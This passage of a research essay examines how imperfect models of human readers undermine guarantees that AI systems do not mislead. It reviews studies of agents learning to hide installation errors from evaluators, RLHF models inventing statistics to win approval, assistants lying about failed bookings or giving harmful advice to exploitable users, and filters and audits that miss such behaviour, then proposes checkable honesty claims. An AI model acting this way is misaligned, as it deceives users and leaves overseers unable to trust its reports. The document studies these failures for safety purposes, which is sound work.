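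In these tests, the model predicts a person's next choice from all their earlier choices. Simulating the whole sequence from the beginning is harder. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested this with a game in which the better option suddenly becomes the worse one, and in some runs Centaur never changed its choice. It also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice that the rule for sorting cards has changed. Centaur was not trained on this task, and it kept using old rules far more often than people do. A model designed for the task did better. Simulating a user through a long conversation is also the harder kind of task, because the model must produce all of the user's turns itself.

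Bowers and colleagues also criticise Centaur's memory, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. Centaur can recall lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and it either remembers a list completely or forgets all of it. A simulated customer with that memory would never lose track of a condition on page three of a contract, so a tester who relied on it would miss one of the most common ways of misleading people.

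*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. This doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to predict behaviour, but a guarantee of non-deception requires knowing what a person believes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine what someone wants or believes.

Specialised training doesn't always help with new questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a model small enough to run on a laptop. On the kinds of opinion survey it was trained on, it matched the real distribution of answers about as well as Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen only a few examples. Each would have needed to change about 6% of its answers to match the distribution exactly. On new questions, the figures were 4.7% for the small model and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

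### A simulated listener that defines deception

A simulated person can be part of the definition of deception as well as a way to predict real people. *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll et al., 2024) defines a speaker as deceptive if the listener does worse than she would have by acting on her earlier beliefs, either in her choices or in the accuracy of her beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) keeps the part about beliefs and turns it into a score called *belief misalignment*.

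Take a list of facts, each either true (1) or false (0), and the listener's belief in each, from 0 to 1. Her *error* is the sum of the distances between her beliefs and the truth. Then:

belief misalignment = (error after the conversation − error before it) / number of messages from the speaker

In one of the tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house, and five of its features matter. Suppose the buyer starts by assuming the house has none of them. In two messages, the seller tells her that it is big and quiet, which is false, and that it has a garage, which is true.

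| Feature | Truth | Belief before | Belief after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Garage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet neighbourhood | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Basement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backyard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 3 |

The score is (3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5. If the seller had also mentioned the basement, the score would have been 0, because two true statements would have cancelled out two lies. If he had spread the same claims over ten messages instead of two, it would have been 0.1. But a buyer who drives across town to see a big, quiet house is unlikely to think she was misled any less in these cases.

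The score does detect paltering (misleading someone with true statements), which a count of lies misses. In one example, a support agent never says that a laptop has a touchscreen, but praises its "responsive panel" until the customer assumes it does. Counting deceptive statements gives that conversation a score of 0.

### Who the listener is

Abdulhai and colleagues have one language model play the speaker and another the listener, which is not told to be suspicious. A language model then reads the conversation and estimates what the listener believes about each fact. The prompt asks for a single whole number, so in practice the listener is recorded as either believing something or not, with nothing in between. Besides the house example, the scenarios are a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two agents dividing up books, hats and balls.

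To check the score, the researchers asked 20 people to rate 60 of these conversations, 15 from each task, on a scale of 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). They then compared the ratings with five automatic measures.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| How deceptive a model rates each message, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |
| Share of messages with false information | 0.609 |
| Share of messages a model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
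| How much the listener's beliefs changed, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |

The two measures that use the listener's beliefs did best, which supports defining deception by its effect on the listener. But with 60 conversations, the gap between 0.788 and 0.738 could easily be due to chance. The second-best measure also doesn't account for what is true, so a seller who corrects all of a buyer's mistakes gets a high deception score.

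More importantly, the 20 people rated how deceptive a conversation looked, but nobody asked them what they had come to believe about the house. People can recognise a misleading sales pitch without believing it, and often don't notice when one has misled them. A correlation with their ratings shows that the score matches people's idea of deception, but not whether the simulated listener ends up believing what a real one would.

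The appendices contain no such comparison, but they do include transcripts with the listener's beliefs after each step, and some of those beliefs are strange. In one transcript, an honest seller tells a buyer that a house is big and quiet and has no garage. The buyer had assumed it had a backyard but now believes it doesn't, although nobody has mentioned one. She then says she would rather not live somewhere quiet. After the seller's next message, about the basement and the backyard, she believes the neighbourhood isn't quiet. The model may have confused what she wants with what she believes. The mistakes disappear by the end, so the score is still sensible. Her error falls from 2 to 0 over three steps, which gives −0.67.

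In the charity example, the worker talks at length about plans for a community kitchen in Kenya and avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues say the score is 0.25 because this leads the donor to think the charity has already helped them. But the donor believed that from the start, so it adds nothing to the score. The whole increase comes from two other beliefs. The donor ends up thinking that the charity has high administrative costs, which is false in this example, and that it is *not* planning the kitchen, which is what most of the conversation was about. The conversation is misleading, so a positive score is right, but it is positive for the wrong reasons.

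The researchers recognise that the measure would go wrong if the listener misunderstood the speaker, but they say the problem doesn't arise because their listener is rational.

Some of their results are also hard to explain if the listener's beliefs follow what the speaker says. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 with ordinary instructions, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. (Scores are rescaled from 0 to 1.) Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model resist the instruction to lie, and that asking for honesty backfired. Another possibility is that the simulated buyer's beliefs don't reliably reflect what the seller told her.

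### Training against the simulated listener

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the score to train a seller, rewarding a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for keeping belief misalignment low in the house task. The trained model scored 0.11 on belief misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. It was also less successful at the task (0.40 against 0.53).

Before rescaling, scores in the house task mostly ran from −1 to 0.5, and a buyer who learned nothing scored 0. If the rescaling simply stretched that range to fit 0 to 1, a buyer who learned nothing would score 0.67. On that reading, even the standard model left its buyers better informed on average than they were before, and the trained model informed them more. Because of the rescaling, a score of 0.49 does not mean that a model deceives about half the time.

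The seller was trained and tested only with simulated buyers. So the experiment shows that training can stop a model from misleading a particular simulated listener. Whether the seller would also mislead people less depends on how similar they are to that listener, and nobody has tested that for this seller.

### Simulated listeners beside real ones

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* compared simulated listeners directly with real ones. No model could reproduce the opinions its human counterparts started with, and when the models generated their own starting opinions, those opinions changed differently from people's. When the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion, the changes some models simulated no longer differed significantly from the human ones.

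Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, studied how people's beliefs change during a conversation. GPT-5 tried to persuade participants of claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and participants reported how much they agreed after each of its messages. About half hardly changed their views. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually moved partway back.

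The researchers also used language models to play the person being persuaded. For one claim, they started each model from a real participant's beliefs and measured how far its final beliefs were from those of other participants who had started with similar beliefs. The plain language model's average error was 0.145, compared with 0.151 when one real participant was used to predict another, so by this test the simulation did about as well as using a real person.

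Moore and colleagues then replaced GPT-5 with a program that repeated one sentence in every turn, stating that the claim was true (or false). This moved the plain model more than GPT-5's arguments did. For one claim about internet censorship, the model's credence started at 0.03, stayed there after GPT-5's arguments, and rose to 0.92 after the repeated sentence. Among six persuaders ranked by their effect on the plain model, the repeated sentence came second, ahead of four leading language models. The researchers assume that this wouldn't work on people, which seems safe for a conversation of four turns.

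They built a better listener by keeping its beliefs outside the language model. The listener has a small network of related beliefs, so when it becomes surer that short videos reduce attention spans, it also becomes somewhat surer that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate claims, a fixed rule adjusts the related beliefs, and the language model then writes the reply. The repeated sentence ranked last of the six against this listener. The listener scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the plain model, though the judge was another language model. Someone has to build a network for each claim, which would be a lot of work for a chatbot that can talk about anything.

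Simulated users also behave differently from people in ordinary conversations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers volunteer their full name, email address and order number, where a real customer says that she needs help with a return. Simulated customers also put up with the assistant's mistakes and rarely get annoyed. Customer-service assistants succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap between real and simulated users. The wording of a tester's question may also affect the answer. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans* (2026) points to the *third-person effect*, people's tendency to think that persuasion works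 better on others than on themselves. A model that has learned this from human writing might answer differently when asked what *you* now believe than when asked what *a reader* would believe.

Agreement with surveys supports using simulated people to estimate what a group of users believes before talking to a system, especially if the simulations draw on interviews. These estimates are useful because users' initial beliefs matter so much, though a tester can often just ask. Agreement with surveys is only weak evidence that simulations can predict what the same users will believe afterwards. Most people's beliefs don't change much in one conversation, so a simulator can be accurate by predicting no change at all. Suppose 1,000 people know that the £9 subscription is monthly, and a chatbot convinces 100 of them that it is a single payment. A simulator that repeats everyone's original answer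 will be right about 900 people, which is better than any method in Park and colleagues' survey test, but it won't detect any of the deception.

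## How errors in the human model void the guarantee

A guarantee can look sound and still fail, just as a simulator can be right about most people and miss all the deception. The guarantee depends on how accurate the human model is for the messages the system actually sends, but developers often measure the model's accuracy on other messages.

Take any measure of how much a message misleads its reader, such as the rise in her credence in a falsehood. For each message,

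real deception = modelled deception + (real deception − modelled deception)

The part in brackets is the human model's error on that message. Averaging over every message the system sends gives an upper limit:

average real deception ≤ average modelled deception + average size of the model's error

If a developer proves that modelled deception averages at most 0.02, and knows that the human model's error averages at most 0.03, then real deception averages at most 0.05. This holds only if the 0.03 is an average over the messages the system sends. If the developer measured it on a random sample of possible messages, it may be far too low, because systems don't choose their messages at random.

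### Ten messages in 10,000

Suppose a developer rewards a shopping assistant for selling subscriptions and bars it from sending any message that the human model flags as misleading. The model scores the remaining 10,000 messages as harmless, and 9,990 of them are. Each of the other ten raises a reader's credence in some falsehood by 0.9.

The model's error averages 0.9 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.0009 over all 10,000 messages, which looks excellent. A tester might draw 500 messages at random and ask real readers what they conclude from each. Each draw misses the ten bad messages with probability 0.999, so the probability that all 500 miss them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. She would need about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding even one. If she finds one and the developer corrects the model's error on that message, the errors on the other nine remain.

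Now suppose those ten messages also sell the most subscriptions. The table shows what happens as the assistant gets better at choosing messages that sell.

| How the assistant picks a message | Chance that it sends one of the ten | Average modelled deception | Average real deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.1% | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Best seller out of 100 random messages | 9.5% | 0 | 0.09 |
| Best seller out of 1,000 random messages | 63% | 0 | 0.57 |
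| Best seller of all | 100% | 0 | 0.9 |

Every row has the same human model, the same filter, and the same chance that the tester's random check finds nothing. In the last row, the assistant sends the ten messages 1,000 times as often as someone picking at random would, so the average error is 1,000 times as large. More generally, if no message is more than *k* times as likely to come from the system as from the tester's sample, the average error on the system's messages is at most *k* times the error she measured. A developer who could keep *k* at 5 could still promise something useful, but training a system to succeed at a task tends to raise *k*.

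The assistant can mislead people without wanting to or knowing that the human model is wrong. Training favours messages that sell, and the filter removes every misleading message except those the human model gets wrong. Mistakes in the other direction don't compensate, because flagging a harmless message takes away something the assistant could have said and leaves no reader better informed.

The example assumes that the assistant gains by misleading people. This is often true in sales, but not everywhere. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion, telling a model to make up facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Where the truth works just as well, the assistant has no particular reason to choose the ten.

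### Training a system to look good

Many developers train AI systems with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human evaluators compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The evaluators may end up with false beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and approved.

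In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what such training produces when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Their human model is a *belief matrix*, with a row for each thing the evaluator might see and a column for each thing that might have happened. Each entry is the probability she assigns to the column's event after seeing the row's observation.

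In their main example, a software agent installs a graphics driver on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a short command that hides any error message, so a log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent stopped there or that it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. This is a simplified version of the matrix for an evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that such a log hides a failure:

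| What the log shows | Agent stopped after the driver | CUDA failed, error hidden | CUDA failed, error shown | CUDA installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver, then an error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Driver, then CUDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *True value to her* | *1* | *−9* | *−4* | *11* |

She dislikes the agent hiding things, so a hidden failure is worth less to her than an open one. Lang and colleagues call this penalty *r*. Here it is 5, so a hidden failure is worth −4 − 5 = −9. Her expected value for a log that shows only the driver is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1, which is better than −4 for an open failure. So when an installation fails, the agent gets a better rating by hiding the error.

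In general, a log that shows only the driver looks worth 1 − *p*(5 + *r*) to her, where *p* is the probability she gives to it hiding a failure. This is more than −4 when *p* is below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 5, the agent learns to hide errors if *p* is under 50%. When Lang and colleagues simulated the training, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

The next table compares the agent's policies if CUDA installs successfully half the time.

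| Policy | True value | Value as it looks to her (20% suspicion) | Value as it looks to her (60% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The honest policy is best, but at 20% suspicion, training produces the policy that hides errors, which appears to be worth 5 but is worth only 1.

Her 20% may have been a fair estimate when she started, if one in five such logs from earlier agents hid a failure. But training on her judgements has produced an agent that never stops after the driver, so every such log from it hides a failure.

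### What the theorem says

Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a better one.

- In *deceptive inflation*, the evaluator overestimates the policy more than she would the better one, and it looks better to her.
- In *overjustification*, she underestimates the policy less than she would the better one, but its true value is lower.

A doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning. If she instead spends the whole hour going through all her work, she doesn't deceive him, since he gets a fuller picture of what she did, but she overjustifies her work, since they have no time left to plan.

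Their main theorem says that a policy that is best only in the evaluator's eyes must show at least one of these problems compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. The proof starts from an equation much like the one for the assistant's messages:

how good a policy looks − how good it is = average overestimate − average underestimate

with both averages taken over the policy's own behaviour. Compared with the truly best policy, the one that looks best has a higher rating and a lower true value, so the difference on the left is larger. The right-hand side can only be larger if she overestimates more or underestimates less. For the agent that hides errors, the overestimate is 5 − 1 = 4, and for the honest one it is 0. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this result and puts it in terms of evaluation error. An inferior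 policy can look best only if errors in its favour make up for what it loses in true value.

Under the theorem, training on human feedback may lead to overjustification instead of deception. Making the evaluator more suspicious can replace deception with overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in five, so the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator with 60% suspicion rates stopping there at −5, because it looks like a hidden failure. She rates trying CUDA openly at −1, so the agent learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show her that it isn't hiding anything.

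The result also assumes that the evaluator compares outputs by their expected value to her, with some random mistakes, and that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues think these assumptions are optimistic and expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice.

### Whether it helps to know the evaluator's beliefs

If the developer knew the belief matrix, training could account for it. When an evaluator approves of the robot hand because she thinks it is holding the ball, the learning algorithm should infer that she likes it when the hand holds the ball. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of their examples by giving the algorithm a simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four, while training that used her beliefs produced the best policy in three.

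In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only how she values the two on average. The learning algorithm could therefore assign a very high value to succeeding with errors hidden without contradicting her feedback. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty *ambiguity*. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck.

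They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief matrix lead to only small errors in what the algorithm infers about the evaluator's values. This is consistent with the example of the ten messages, where a human model with a tiny average error failed completely, because the theorem measures the error of the whole matrix in a way that makes it large if even one row is badly wrong. The theorem could therefore cover a model that is slightly wrong about every message, but not one that is perfect on 9,990 messages and very wrong on ten. The limit on the error in the inferred values also gets weaker as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous. Lang and Forré later studied broader belief models that don't have to be exact.

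An ideal evaluator would avoid the problem. Lang and colleagues show that if she knows the system's exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons by Bayes' rule, then her average rating of the policy equals its true value. In the example, she would know that this agent always hides its failures, so she would give −9 to a log that shows only the driver, and the honest policy would score higher. But, like the ideal reader of a seller's messages, she needs to know in advance how the system behaves. She could rate it correctly without reading any logs, so the result doesn't help an evaluator who reads the logs to find out how it behaves.

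*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that answer questions. Suppose the evaluator sometimes makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, so that its best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about her verdict. If its reward depends on agreeing with her, a sufficiently capable system will give the answer she expects, as the human simulator does in the diamond example and for the same reason.

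### Training on the approval of real people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real evaluators and ordinary training. Their models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs. The researchers knew which answers were correct, but the evaluators had to decide for themselves, with three minutes per question and ten per program. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs.

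Training on approval relies on an implicit human model, roughly that people approve correct work and reject wrong work. Wen and colleagues measured how often the evaluators approved wrong work or rejected correct work, before and after training.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; predicted approval on this kind of task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
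| Questions; predicted preference in general chatbot use | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. For the programs, the assumption that people approve what is correct held for 69% of verdicts before training and 54% after. The evaluators had not become less skilled, but they were now judging outputs that training had selected for winning approval. A guarantee based on the 69% measured before training would have been wrong after it.

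The trained question-answering model invented statistics and chose quotations that supported its wrong answers, whereas the original model had often contradicted itself. Wrong programs became harder to read but still passed the evaluators' tests. One program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator thought of.

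Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible people don't explain them either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, made more mistakes after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its answers improved, and it misled evaluators far less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore came from the approval signal, not from training as such.

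The reward for programs was also a good model of the evaluators. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators, so by the usual standard for simulated people this simple rule was nearly as good as a person.

The approval data may also be unreliable before any training begins. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people who rate AI outputs often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. In two datasets of such ratings, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. A reward model trained on all the raters would have learned some of the noise as though it were opinion.

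### Misleading a few users

An assistant that learns from its own users' ratings can also treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been safety-trained, and it behaved well almost everywhere. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users couldn't see this. Users tended to dislike hearing about the error, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or theft by users who gave good ratings to answers that supported what they wanted to do.

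In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The assistant learned to recognise these users from what it knew about them, and gave them harmful advice while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average over all users would have hidden most of the harmful behaviour.

Two attempts to fix the problem partly backfired. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but made the model look safer on standard tests. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked in some settings. In the booking service, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted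 to go to New York in this weather. The filter had the same role as the human model in the example of the ten messages, and training led the assistant to harmful behaviour that the filter missed.

The users and their ratings were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real users reward harmful answers. But the assistant found harmful strategies within a few rounds of training just by trying variations at random.

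### How far one can optimise

Both experiments used models that are small and old by now. Research on *over-optimisation* examines more generally what happens as a system gets better at satisfying an imperfect reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which raising the imperfect reward lowers the true one. The best-known experiments, by Gao and colleagues (2023), used a fixed "gold" model in place of human raters so the researchers could look up the true reward. As training moved a system away from its starting point, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The score that training maximised kept improving, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which found the same pattern across different training methods and model sizes.

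These experiments measure movement away from the starting point by comparing how likely each output is before and after training, a measure much like *k* in the example of the ten messages. So some optimisation against the human model helps, but too much does harm. The turning point is hard to find without a gold model, which nobody has for real people. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback postpones the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

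*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews how model size affects over-optimisation. Larger reward models led to higher true rewards, which suggests that a better human model gives some protection. The size of the system being trained made little difference in one study, but that study tested only two sizes. In another study, which trained systems directly on preference data without a reward model, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. In other work, though, more capable agents often exploited a badly specified reward, scoring higher on it than weaker agents and lower on the true one. This evidence doesn't settle whether today's much more capable systems exploit reward errors more.

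### Whether the failure is silent

A *silent failure* happens when a guarantee stops holding but all its checks still pass. In the example of the ten messages, the model flagged nothing, its average error was tiny and the random sample would probably have been clean. A silent failure might still be discovered, and an assumption that failed in public is a useful comparison for human models.

Computer scientists had long relied on the *exponential-time hypothesis*, which holds that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of simple conditions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic released its own soon after. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog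 Computational Complexity, lists some of the results that had depended on the hypothesis. One was that, *if the hypothesis is true*, finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other also takes exponential time. Because the result included that condition, anyone who read it could see that its conclusion was no longer supported.

The hypothesis was already false when Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. Results that relied on it had no support for 27 years, and here too nobody knew until someone found the algorithm that refuted it. The field could then deal with the failure because the assumption was a precise public statement, others could check the refutation, and researchers had recorded which results depended on the assumption.

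A developer who says that an assistant doesn't mislead its users rarely states which model of those users the claim assumes. If the model is private, outsiders can't show that it is wrong. The nearest thing to a refutation would be a survey showing that people drew false conclusions from messages that the model scored as harmless. One misread message wouldn't be enough, because a human model is usually meant to be right only about most people. The survey would also have to cover the messages that the system actually sends, and its result might not last. A refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis would be permanent, but a human model can be right in March and wrong in June because the developer has retrained the assistant.

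The obvious reply is that people would notice sooner or later, since complaints, audits and changes in users' behaviour are signals too.

*Complaints* can expose some falsehoods. A customer who thinks she will pay £9 once will see a second charge on her bank statement, and a traveller with an imaginary booking will find out at the airport. Even when people find out, many say nothing, as the voters with altered ballots showed. A man who takes a useless memory supplement may never learn that it doesn't work, and so may never complain.

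*Audits* can go further, because an auditor can look at things the user never saw. In *AgentDecept* (2026), an independent language model audits an AI agent by comparing what the agent told its user with the record of what it did. The auditor looks for reports that falsify, conceal or equivocate, and doesn't count a failure as deceptive if the agent reports it faithfully. An audit like this should catch the agent that hid its CUDA errors, if the record still includes them. But the auditor has to decide whether a report "materially misleads the user" without asking the user, so it relies on a human model of its own.

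An auditor can also ask readers directly, and she is more likely to find the failure if she samples messages the assistant sends rather than all the messages it could send. In the worst case, every message she draws is among the ten, and a few dozen readers would be enough to expose the problem. A random sample of 500 real conversations from Williams and colleagues' therapy setting would include about ten with gameable users, and almost certainly at least one. The standard tests for flattery and toxic language that Williams and colleagues ran showed no difference when 2% of users were gameable, because those tests use their own prompts instead of real conversations.

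Even an auditor who looks at the right messages must know the truth and be able to recognise a misleading message. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated plausible answers from language models had trouble spotting logical contradictions and subtle biases. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models can be misled like anyone else. Automated detection can also perform poorly. A method that almost perfectly detects wrong programs from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' models, which nobody had sabotaged.

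*Changed behaviour* is the hardest signal to read, because customers may cancel either because they feel misled or because money is tight. Changes in the system can be more informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how researchers detect over-optimisation by checking whether the score from the reward model used in training keeps rising while the score from a separate reference model does not. A developer could compare two human models in the same way, but if both learned from the same kind of data, they may make the same mistakes, and their scores would not diverge.

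All these signals get weaker if developers use them to decide what to train or release. A developer who retrains the assistant whenever complaints rise is selecting for messages that people don't complain about, which include both honest messages and misleading ones that people never detect. People would eventually have discovered the booking assistant's lies when they tried to travel. After the researchers added the filter, the assistant talked people out of their trips instead, and people who don't travel won't find out at the airport that anything was wrong.

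## Writing and checking a guarantee with an imperfect human model

No developer can rule out a silent failure, but a developer who writes down what a claim assumes gives other people a way to find one. Suppose a company wants to tell customers and a regulator that its shopping assistant, which sells the £9 monthly subscription, doesn't mislead people. It has to do five things:

1. Name the people and the propositions. The people might be all adults in Britain who buy through the assistant. The propositions should be ones that matter to the purchase, such as the cost in the first year. Publishing the list before testing stops the developer from choosing it after seeing the results.
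2. Choose the target-belief condition. For example, a customer might count as misled if she is more than 50% sure of something false when she is about to pay. The developer can publish a separate figure for people who are 30% to 50% sure, so that a system that leaves customers half-persuaded doesn't look harmless.
3. Name the human model and who vouches for it. Even a test on real people relies on a model, because the tester assumes that paid participants read the way customers do. An outside testing firm is a better choice than a team whose bonuses depend on sales.
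4. State the permitted error. This means both how many customers the assistant may mislead and how confident the tester is in that number.
5. Describe what would show the claim to be wrong, and let outsiders look for it.

Here is a weak version of the claim:

> Our assistant is designed to be honest. In our tests, 99% of its statements about products were accurate.

This could be true of an assistant that quotes "£9" and leaves 60% of customers thinking they will pay once, because £9 is an accurate price. The claim doesn't mention what customers believe, so no survey of customers could contradict it. A better version is longer:

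> This claim covers adults in Britain who buy a subscription through version 4.2 of our assistant. It covers three facts: the total first-year cost, whether the payment repeats, and how to cancel. We count a customer as misled if, on reaching the payment page, she is more than 50% sure of a false answer about any of them. Out of every 100 customers, the assistant misleads at most 2 more than a plain page listing the same facts. In May, an outside firm tested 3,000 people who used the assistant and 3,000 who read the plain page. It counted 5.2% of the assistant group and 4.6% of the plain-page group as misled. We are 95% confident that the true difference is below 1.6 points. Of those who used the assistant, 90% knew the first-year cost. We assume that the firm's participants read as carefully as our customers do. The claim lapses when we retrain the assistant, or after six months. Researchers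 may ask for a random sample of conversations and repeat the test. We will withdraw the claim if they find a difference above 2 points.

The plain page accounts for people who would have got the facts wrong anyway. The 90% figure matters because an assistant could avoid misleading anyone by refusing to discuss prices, which would help nobody. The assumption about careful reading is the weakest part, since voters checked their ballots well when researchers made them do so and badly otherwise. The firm could test this assumption by questioning some real customers on the payment page.

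### A human model that only has to cover the true one

A developer may still want a human model for training, where asking people about every message would take too long. Lang and Forré studied how far such a model can differ from the real person and still give the right results. In their setting, a developer uses an evaluator's ratings of an AI system's behaviour to try to learn what she wants.

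They describe behaviour by its *features*, the high-level properties the evaluator cares about. The *feature-belief function* maps what she sees to the strength she believes each feature has. Her rating is the sum of these believed strengths, each multiplied by how much she values the feature.

One of their examples concerns an evaluator who judges computer code and misses a security flaw. This is a simplified version with made-up ratings:

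| Block of code | What it contains | What she believes it contains | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid, simple | Valid, simple | 4 |
| B | Valid, security flaw | Valid | 3 |
| C | Valid, security flaw | Valid, security flaw | −4 |

Her rating of B shows that she values validity at 3, so her rating of A shows that she values simplicity at 1. Neither rating shows what she thinks of security flaws, so from these two alone a learning algorithm could conclude that she likes them. Her rating of C shows that 3 plus the value of a flaw equals −4, so a flaw is worth −7 to her. The algorithm can then calculate that B is worth 3 − 7 = −4 to her, even though she rated it 3 and still hasn't noticed the flaw.

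A belief model is *complete* if the evaluator's ratings determine the value of everything the system could do. Roughly, she has to notice every *kind* of flaw at least sometimes, though not every flaw. The developer also has to know that she missed the flaw in B.

In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's features exactly, so Lang and Forré define when a substitute model is good enough. A substitute *covers* the true model if, whatever she values, some set of weights on the substitute's features reproduces both her ratings and the true values. They prove that if the substitute covers the true model and is complete, any weights that reproduce her ratings also give the true values.

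A developer can cover the evaluator's model with a more detailed one, but the extra detail can make the developer's model incomplete. In another example, a robot hand on a two-by-two grid should press a button while the evaluator watches from below. She doesn't care which corner the button is in. A model that lists every position separately covers hers. But from below she can't tell some mirror-image positions apart, so the developer can't learn from her ratings whether she values them differently. The model becomes complete only if the developer also assumes that mirror-image positions are worth the same.

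Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. The internal activity of a very capable model would serve as the features. A second version of the model would represent what the evaluator believes. This could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. The developer would fit weights to the evaluator's ratings using the second version, then apply those weights to the first.

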